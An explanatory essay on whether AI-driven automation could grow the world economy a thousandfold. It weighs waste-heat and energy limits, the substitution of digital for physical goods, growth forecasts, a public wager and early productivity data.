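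The history of computing is mainly evidence about what happens when one thing gets cheaper and most others don't. If AI and robots took over nearly every job at about the same time, fewer goods would be slow to get cheaper, and the low elasticities of the past would matter much less, except for things that people still wanted from each other or could not get more of.

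## Whether digital output can grow while physical output stands still

Robots could not increase the Earth's capacity to lose heat. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by radiating it into space. A thousandfold rise in output would therefore be much easier if most of the growth came from things that need little energy or material, such as digital goods.

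### How much energy the Earth could bear

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. A thousandfold rise in energy use would bring it to about 19,000 terawatts. By the figures in the physicist Thomas Murphy's *Limits to economic growth*, the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the economy would release about a sixth as much heat as the sun supplies.

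Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming this would cause:

warming = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's present surface temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero. Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3), and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,360 watts per square metre). The table applies the formula to four levels of energy use.

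| Energy use compared with today | Terawatts | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 times | 200 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 39 | 11 |

A thousandfold rise in energy use would add about ten times as much heat as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because the formula leaves out effects that amplify warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. This is partly why climate scientists expect about 3 degrees of warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

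These figures apply if the energy comes from fuels such as coal or uranium, which would not otherwise have released their heat. Solar panels add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed much of the sunlight they absorb anyway. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a panel that reflects 10 percent of the light, in a place that used to reflect 30 percent, adds new heat equal to 22 percent of the energy it absorbs.

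But generating 20,000 terawatts would take solar panels on about nine-tenths of the planet, oceans included, because about half of incoming sunlight reaches the ground and good panels turn about a quarter of that into electricity. Even if electric machines could do the same work with a third of the energy, the panels would cover an area about as large as all the world's land.

Erdil and Besiroglu worry less about these limits. They estimate that sunlight leaves room for about a thousandfold rise in energy use, but they don't consider waste heat or what the solar panels would displace. They treat land as the tighter limit. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and they round this to room for a hundredfold expansion. That would allow 30 percent annual growth for about 18 years with no improvement in efficiency, so their argument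 supports a period of explosive growth better than it supports a thousandfold rise.

Moving industry into space would remove the heat limit, because machines there could radiate heat without warming the Earth. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use. A blog post, *Can an economy keep on growing?*, objects that space is hostile to human life and the distances are enormous. This matters less for robots, which don't need air. But at 30 percent growth, robots would have to build most of the economy's industry off the Earth within about 26 years.

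### Growth with less energy

Economists call it "decoupling" when GDP grows faster than the use of energy and materials. The decoupling is relative if energy use still grows and absolute if it doesn't.

Energy use has grown more slowly than the economy for decades, a pattern called relative decoupling. Over the past 75 years the world economy has grown 14-fold and energy demand sixfold, according to the Energy Institute. If the same relationship held, an economy a thousand times larger would use about 110 times as much energy. The waste heat would then warm the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide. That would do great harm but would not make a thousandfold rise impossible.

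The relationship may not hold, because machine efficiency has a limit. Murphy points out that electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as filament bulbs, but could at most become three times as efficient as they are now. Murphy expects efficiency to improve by much less than tenfold in most uses. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is now wasted as heat, so eliminating all of that waste would triple the useful energy, but only once.

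Whether rich countries have achieved absolute decoupling is more disputed. The economist Noah Smith says in *The Metaverse and (near-)infinite economic growth*, on Noahpinion, that American GDP has kept rising while the country's use of energy, fresh water, copper and aluminium has fallen. He attributes the fall to people switching to goods that are less material, not to factories moving abroad. Parrique, an economist who supports degrowth, replies that such reductions have been too small, too inconsistent and too short-lived to make growth sustainable. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the apparent decoupling came from outsourcing industry.

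The world as a whole cannot outsource anything, and its energy use rose by 1.7 percent in 2025. It also rose by 1.1 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, largely because of growth in the United States, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. These figures suggest that absolute decoupling can't yet be counted on, though one year doesn't overturn a long trend.

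Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by only about 1.1 percent a year. If that rate continued and energy use stayed flat, the economy would take about 625 years to grow a thousandfold.

### Virtual worlds

Smith's main argument, which does not depend on these trends, is that value comes from how materials are arranged, so people can create more of it without using more material. A phone smashed with a hammer contains the same silicon and cobalt as before, but it is no longer valuable. Young Americans in the 1950s drove around all night to have fun and show off. Smith thinks their grandchildren get much the same from smartphones, with far less petrol and steel.

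To show how far this could go, Smith imagines a perfect computer simulation of the Earth in 1600, including the minds of its 554 million people. Over time, the simulated people invent steam engines, cars and aeroplanes, and buy them in digital markets. Their GDP rises enormously, even though simulating every particle of a planet with cars takes no more computing than simulating one without.

Smith admits that nobody could build this simulation. It shows that growth without extra physical resources is possible in principle, but only because everyone in the story lives inside the computer. Food, houses and travel are all digital there, so the supply of everything people buy can grow. People with bodies would still spend money on things the simulation could not supply.

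In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy reconstructs a dinner conversation with an economist, who suggests that everyone could own a virtual mansion. Murphy replies that each resident might need a supercomputer like the one at the University of California, San Diego, which used about 5 megawatts, or 50,000 times as much power as a person. For 8 billion people, that would come to 40,000 terawatts, twice what the world would use if today's energy use grew a thousandfold.

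That estimate depends more on how much energy old computers used than on what virtual mansions would need. If the energy needed for each calculation halved every year and a half, as it did for decades, a 50,000-fold saving would take about 23 years. At the other extreme, a reader of *Can an economy keep on growing?* guesses that equipment to keep a human brain alive without a body might need 200 watts. The brain itself runs on about 20. At 200 watts each, 8 billion people would need 1.6 terawatts, less than a tenth of today's energy supply, plus whatever their virtual worlds used.

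Murphy also doubts that everyone would want to live this way, and argues that any holdouts would keep energy use from falling very low. Smith answers on Noahpinion that a hundred people who refused virtual life would not stop the economy growing, because everyone else's living standards could still rise. Smith is right if the holdouts account for little of total spending, but they would matter a great deal if half the world's spending still went to physical goods.

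### Whether energy could become almost free

Murphy's best-known objection is about prices. Suppose physical output stops growing when it makes up half the economy, and the rest grows enough to make the whole economy ten times larger each century. Physical goods make up 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. After 300 years, when the economy is a thousand times larger, people spend 0.05 percent of their income on all their food, energy and materials.

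Murphy finds this absurd, because nobody can live without these things and their supply is limited. If they were that cheap, one person could buy them all and raise the price. Murphy therefore expects their share of spending to stop falling eventually. If that share could not fall below 25 percent, the economy would stop growing once it had doubled. At the dinner, the economist accepted that energy's share, then about 10 percent of GDP, could not fall below 1 percent. By Murphy's reasoning, that would allow the economy to grow only tenfold.

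Smith replies that air is also essential and limited, yet it is free and nobody has cornered the market. Anyone who tried would push up the price until they had to stop buying, and would probably lose money when they sold. The example shows that essential things aren't always expensive, but air is free because there is more of it than people want. If waste heat forced the world to cap its energy use, people would compete for the limited supply, and energy could stay expensive.

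A floor on the cost of physical goods would not stop real GDP from growing. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods, and the quantity of those goods never changes. If digital output doubles, the price of digital goods can halve relative to physical goods, leaving the spending shares unchanged. People then have the same quantity of physical goods as before and twice as many digital ones. Real GDP rises by about 68 percent, and it can rise by the same percentage with every further doubling of digital output.

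Murphy argues that once energy's share of spending reaches its minimum, any further rise in spending is just inflation. This overlooks the extra digital goods. In an epilogue to the dialogue, Murphy accepts that life could keep getting better with fixed energy and fixed GDP, perhaps for thousands of years, but doubts that it could improve by 2 percent a year. Murphy calls such improvement development, not growth. Smith says that economists would call it growth, and that Murphy has therefore conceded the argument. Smith still expects growth to end eventually, because people will find it easier to change their desires than to keep satisfying them.

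### Economies per atom

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculates that if the economy grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

Some readers replied that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more matter. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky imagines someone inventing an experience worth 10^71 times as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A person who valued it that highly and did not mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Karnofsky grants that such an experience is possible in theory, but would expect that if people ever learned to arrange matter so well, they would reach the limit quickly rather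 than grow the economy 2 percent a year for thousands of years.

This is a strong argument against endless growth, but a thousandfold rise is far smaller. By the same reasoning, people should accept a 999 in 1,000 risk of death for a life a thousand times as valuable. Few would take that risk for an income of $14 million a year, roughly what the world average would be. This means real GDP can rise a thousandfold without making life a thousand times as valuable. Karnofsky's argument is about value, so it doesn't rule out such an income.

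### How much digital output it would take

If physical output stands still, only digital output adds to real GDP, and the share-weighted rule becomes

growth of real GDP = s × growth of digital output

where s is the digital share of spending. If that share never changes and digital output rises by a factor of D, real GDP rises by a factor of D^s. For real GDP to grow a thousandfold, digital output has to rise by

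D = 10^(3/s)

If half of all spending goes to digital goods, digital output would have to rise a millionfold to make the economy a thousand times larger while physical output stands still. If only a tenth does, digital output would have to rise by a factor of 10^30. Smith put the digital economy at a little over 15 percent of world GDP in 2021, and at 15 percent the required factor would be 10^20.

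The share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between digital and physical goods is exactly 1. In general, as long as tastes don't shift with income,

digital spending ÷ physical spending = starting ratio × D^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the digital share shrinks as digital output grows, and growth dies out. If σ is above 1, the share rises.

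Suppose σ is 1.5, which makes the exponent one-third, and people start by spending half their money on digital goods and half on physical ones. If digital output rises 6,859-fold while physical output stays the same, the ratio of digital to physical spending rises from 1 to 19, the cube root of 6,859. Digital goods then take 95 percent of spending, and real GDP is a thousand times larger. Physical goods still take 5 percent, a hundred times the share that Murphy found absurd. Murphy's figure would be right only if digital goods never got cheaper relative to physical ones.

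The table shows how much digital output would have to rise for real GDP to grow a thousandfold or, if that is impossible, how large the economy could get.

| Elasticity | 10 percent digital today | 50 percent digital today | 90 percent digital today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Impossible (at most 1.1 times today's output) | Impossible (at most 2 times) | Impossible (at most 10 times) |
| 0.8 | Impossible (at most 1.5 times) | Impossible (at most 16 times) | 18,000-fold |
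| 1 | 10^30 | 1 million-fold | 2,150-fold |
| 1.5 | 750,000-fold | 6,900-fold | 1,330-fold |

Smith's case for virtual worlds therefore depends on digital goods replacing physical ones, as well as being enjoyable. A virtual holiday raises the elasticity if people take it instead of a real one, but a film they watch on the flight to a real holiday doesn't.

The history of computing suggests that the elasticity of substitution between digital and physical goods is about 0.94. This is close enough to 1 that potential growth depends heavily on the initial share of spending on digital goods. If that share is 15 percent, the economy could grow at most 13-fold. If it is 50 percent, the economy could grow a thousandfold, but digital output would have to increase about 300 million times. Even these figures assume that people keep finding new uses for computing.

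Two things could make the task easier. People who have plenty of food and furniture might spend a larger share of any extra income on digital goods, even if those goods are poor substitutes for physical ones. Physical goods can also get better without getting heavier. A pill that cures a disease may contain no more material than one that only relieves it, but it counts as more output. Physical output could therefore still grow somewhat in an economy with fixed supplies of energy and materials.

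### What digital output runs on

Digital goods need chips and electricity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use 950 in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand. Its November 2026 forecast for 2030 is about 1,000, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). The Energy Institute's count for 2025 is much higher, at 788 terawatt-hours, according to Rice University.

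Data centres use an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the IEA, or about 0.3 percent of the world's energy supply. A thousandfold rise in their electricity use would take 55 terawatts, nearly three times the world's current energy use. Finding that much energy would be very hard, but the waste heat would be only about a tenth of a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. A millionfold rise would take 55,000 terawatts, nearly half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. So a very large rise in digital output would also need more efficient computing.

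The IEA finds that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, according to Enlit. If all that electricity had gone to the same kind of task, the number of tasks would have risen at least 15-fold in a year. However, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that people are also giving AI tasks that use more energy.

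In the next few years, the supply of equipment may matter more than the supply of energy. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the things holding up new data centres. The supply of each can grow, so these are temporary limits.

Physics sets a lasting limit on how much computing a fixed supply of energy can support. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 chip uses roughly 60 million times that for each simple operation. According to Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, the energy needed for a given amount of computing has halved every year and a half over the past 60 years, which is a trillionfold improvement. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in less than 40 years, and probably sooner, because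 each operation erases many bits.

Computing could grow a millionfold on Earth. If engineers made chips a thousand times more efficient, that growth would require 55 terawatts of electricity, a thousand times what data centres use now. But even the solar system could not support a 10^30-fold increase. If computers like today's ran on the sun's entire output and reached Landauer's limit, they could do less than 10^24 times as much computing as data centres do now.

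Digital output can grow faster than computing, since a million people can watch the same film and better programs can do more with the same chip. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. But better programs probably won't provide the remaining factor of a million.

### Hardware and software

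Growiec and colleagues build a model around the difference between physical work and instructions. They write

output = F(X, S)

Growiec and colleagues divide the inputs to production into hardware, which includes machines, computers and human muscle, and software, which includes computer programs and human thinking. They treat the two as complements. A bakery, for example, needs both ovens and recipes, and one oven can bake only so much bread however good the recipes get. In their model, if hardware stays fixed while software improves without limit, output approaches a ceiling.

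The split fits American history reasonably well. Growiec and colleagues find that between 1968 and 2019, software in this broad sense grew consistently faster than hardware, and that improvements in workers' skills contributed most to growth, followed by computer programs. This is evidence that better instructions can drive growth for decades, but hardware was growing too, so we can't tell from this period what would have happened if hardware had stood still.

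Growiec and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to make growth about ten times faster. Once programs can do all the thinking, every new computer adds to both hardware and software, so the economy can grow by building more machines. They assume that energy and raw materials never run short, so their model can't show whether that growth would reach a thousandfold before waste heat became a problem.

The model also has only one kind of output, so better software in it can make more bread with the same oven, but can't switch the oven's electricity to a virtual holiday that people would prefer to the bread. Smith expects future growth to come from that kind of switch, and the model doesn't test whether people would make it.

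## How fast it could happen

An economy that grows 30 percent a year becomes a thousand times larger in 26 years, while one that grows 2.3 percent a year takes about 300 years. Growth forecasts for the next decade span an even wider range than these two rates.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles predictions of how much AI will add to growth. The table shows some of them. The smaller figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to GDP and others to productivity.

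| Forecaster | Date | Period | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 10 years | 0.07 points a year extra |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | To 2035 | 0.15 points a year extra |
| OECD | June 2025 | 10 years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year extra |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 10 years | 0.7 to 1.3 points a year extra |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 points a year extra |
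| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Full automation within 20 years | Growth of about 18 percent a year |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | March 2025 | By 2035 | Growth of 30 percent a year |

The last two rows are model results, and people who build such models don't always believe the results. For example, Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

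Company leaders' predictions are mostly near the bottom of the table. Besides those from Amodei and others described earlier, Imas cites Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. In October 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That is only about 7 percent growth a year, and less if the figure includes inflation.

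Surveys give much lower numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the usual official and private forecasts. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050. The median AI expert expected 5.3 percent, as Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports. A thousandfold rise would take about 200 years at 3.5 percent and 134 years at 5.3 percent.

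### Which assumptions produce the spread

Acemoglu and the team of Aghion and Bunel use the same formula but get answers ten times apart:

productivity gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs behind Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, and that doing so would save 27 percent of the cost. With labour's share at 53.5 percent, productivity rises by 0.66 percent in ten years. For the same four inputs, Aghion and Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, which gives 6.8 percent. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but because the inputs are multiplied together, their estimate is about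 ten times his.

This formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI did every task at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for ten years. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out what owners might do with the savings, such as building more machines.

GATE includes that reinvestment, but assumes a great deal of it. In the model, a planner chooses the level of investment that is best for households in the long run, which for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. The five largest American technology investors spent $381 billion that year.

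People also disagree about what very capable AI would do. In the survey of economists and others, this explained more of the experts' disagreement than their views on how capable AI would become. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes an attempt to resolve the dispute through argument. In 2022, 89 skilled forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while 80 AI experts gave a 25 percent chance. After the two groups read each other's reasoning, the forecasters lowered their estimate to 2.5 percent and the experts didn't change theirs. A later group of 22 people each spent between 20 and 80 hours on the other side's case, and their views didn't converge either. The article concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak compared with people's initial beliefs.

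### Five things that would have to go right

Moll and Imas expect AI to keep improving very quickly, but they expect its effects on GDP to arrive with "long and variable lags". They advise starting with how much richer people will be in 15 years and working back to the growth rate this requires. They point out that a slow start raises the rate needed later. If growth stayed at 2 percent a year for the first five years, incomes would have to grow 6.1 percent a year over the next ten to double by year 15, and 25 percent a year to rise tenfold.

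They agree that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace workers. But they argue that the model then relies on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, and do not shift to messy jobs, human-made services or goods that need scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
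4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economy's value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only 17 percent. But they are not independent. AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, so the chance would be higher.

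The assumptions also differ in how much they matter. The second is a serious obstacle, since computers lost a third of their share of American GDP while becoming vastly cheaper. The fifth is probably unnecessary, because an economy in which robots build robots could grow very fast with the technology it already has. Cyberattacks would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down for long, because if they destroyed a constant 5 percent of output every year, output would be lower but could grow just as fast.

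Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say it is not a forecast. At those rates, the economy would take 142 to 176 years to grow a thousandfold. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect faster growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed a lot. That may be true, but economists' surroundings could lead them to expect too little.

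### The wager

Moll has bet against very fast growth, on terms agreed on X on August 15 and 16, 2026, and set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems.

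| Fast-growth side | Stake | Other side | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Official BEA figures will decide the bet, and the payments rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill, a philosopher, wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. The bet may have grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), citing the economist Arnold Kling, puts Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000, with Dwarkesh Patel also on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson also on Moll's.

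At odds of four to one, the bet is fair for someone who thinks such a year has a 20 percent chance of happening. A win for Moll would be weaker evidence against fast growth than it sounds. Moll would win even if incomes grew 14 percent a year for seven years, which would make Americans two and a half times richer.

### The case for expecting faster growth

Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but it could still rise quickly before reaching that limit. Suppose machines took over 30 percent of all work at almost no cost, and the people who used to do it moved to the remaining tasks. By the earlier formula for scarce tasks, output would double at an elasticity of 0.5. Growth would average 3.6 percent a year if this took 20 years, or about 20 percent a year if it took four. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, growth over those four years would average nearly 14 percent a year.

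GATE, Epoch AI's model, gives similar results. Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges in the model more easily than one might expect, and Cunningham quotes a finding that growth could exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated. So double-digit growth could begin before machines can do everything, but only if firms adopt AI and workers change jobs within a few years. Moll and Imas doubt that these changes would happen so fast, and neither calculation shows that they would.

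Investors seem to expect large economic gains from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that five technology companies expect to invest about $755 billion in 2026, up from $155 billion in 2022. Assuming that this investment will just break even, they calculate that AI businesses would have to become about 2.7 times more productive, which would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030.

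They then suppose that further jumps of the same size might follow, with a 50 percent chance in each of two years. If both jumps happen, the gain by 2030 is 58 points. They put expected long-run growth at about 7 percent a year, which would make the economy a thousand times larger in about a century. However, only the 5 points come fairly directly from the investment figures. The 50 percent chance is an assumption, and even the 5 points reflect what companies need to happen, which may not happen.

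Some people in AI would find even these numbers low. One speaker on Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* predicted that economists would call a forecast of 10 percent growth by 2035 insanely high, while people in AI would call it insanely low.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economic research institute has published a model for comparing these expectations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides work into tasks that either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work. Workers who lose those jobs take time to find others. AI also raises the return on capital, which attracts more capital, and slightly speeds up research.

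The scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it helps. The MIT Stone Center reports the inputs below.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often AI is used for those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where it is used | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
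| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work that uses AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

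The extreme case includes no advances in robotics, and faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity. Double-digit growth therefore does not require all five of Moll and Imas's assumptions, at least for a year or two. But the model stops in 2030. Growth would slow again once AI had spread through office work, unless robots then took over physical jobs.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults when AI would manage eight tasks of increasing difficulty. They also asked how widely people would use it, how much it would help, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would need to find jobs. With the median answers as inputs, the model projects GDP 8 percent higher by 2030 and cognitive employment 4 percent lower, close to the substantial scenario. The GDP gain amounts to about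 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over the model's six years. When researchers asked the public about growth directly in the other survey, the median answer was only about half a point above the usual forecasts, so the public's expectations seem to depend a good deal on how researchers ask about them.

### What the data show so far

AI has already changed what American companies invest in, but has had much less effect on GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra building had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The increase was about 0.6 percent including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to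 spend.

The reason is that, although spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' GDP. Investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has also fallen, from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

These estimates cover only the demand the boom creates. A thousandfold rise would have to come from what the machines produce, and Furman sees only small and debatable signs of that so far.

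Productivity figures are a little more encouraging. Output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That was later revised to 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was lower, at 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, later revised to 2.4 percent.

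Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, and the current period began three years before ChatGPT was released. In manufacturing, where robots would have to make a large difference, productivity has barely grown since 2019.

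### Why slow growth now is weak evidence

Nearly all the difference between Anthropic's three scenarios appears after 2027, so today's figures fit both the modest scenario and the early years of the extreme one. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that weak links, the tasks that limit overall output, slow AI's effects without removing them. Jones adds that growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if machines took over nearly all of these tasks.

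Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will eventually cause explosive growth. If it never will, the chance of seeing only ordinary growth up to 2026 was, say, 99 percent. If it will, there was still perhaps a 90 percent chance that explosive growth would not have started yet. Seeing ordinary growth should then lower the person's estimate from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

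A few years of fast growth also would not settle whether AI could make the economy a thousand times larger. If AI automated 30 percent of work in four years, output could double and then level off. It would still have to grow 500-fold to reach a thousand times its original size.

Ordinary growth would be much stronger evidence if it continued after machines, including robots, could do most jobs cheaply. The models of full automation predict that output would then accelerate within years. If it didn't, despite plenty of investment, something other than a shortage of workers would have to be limiting growth.
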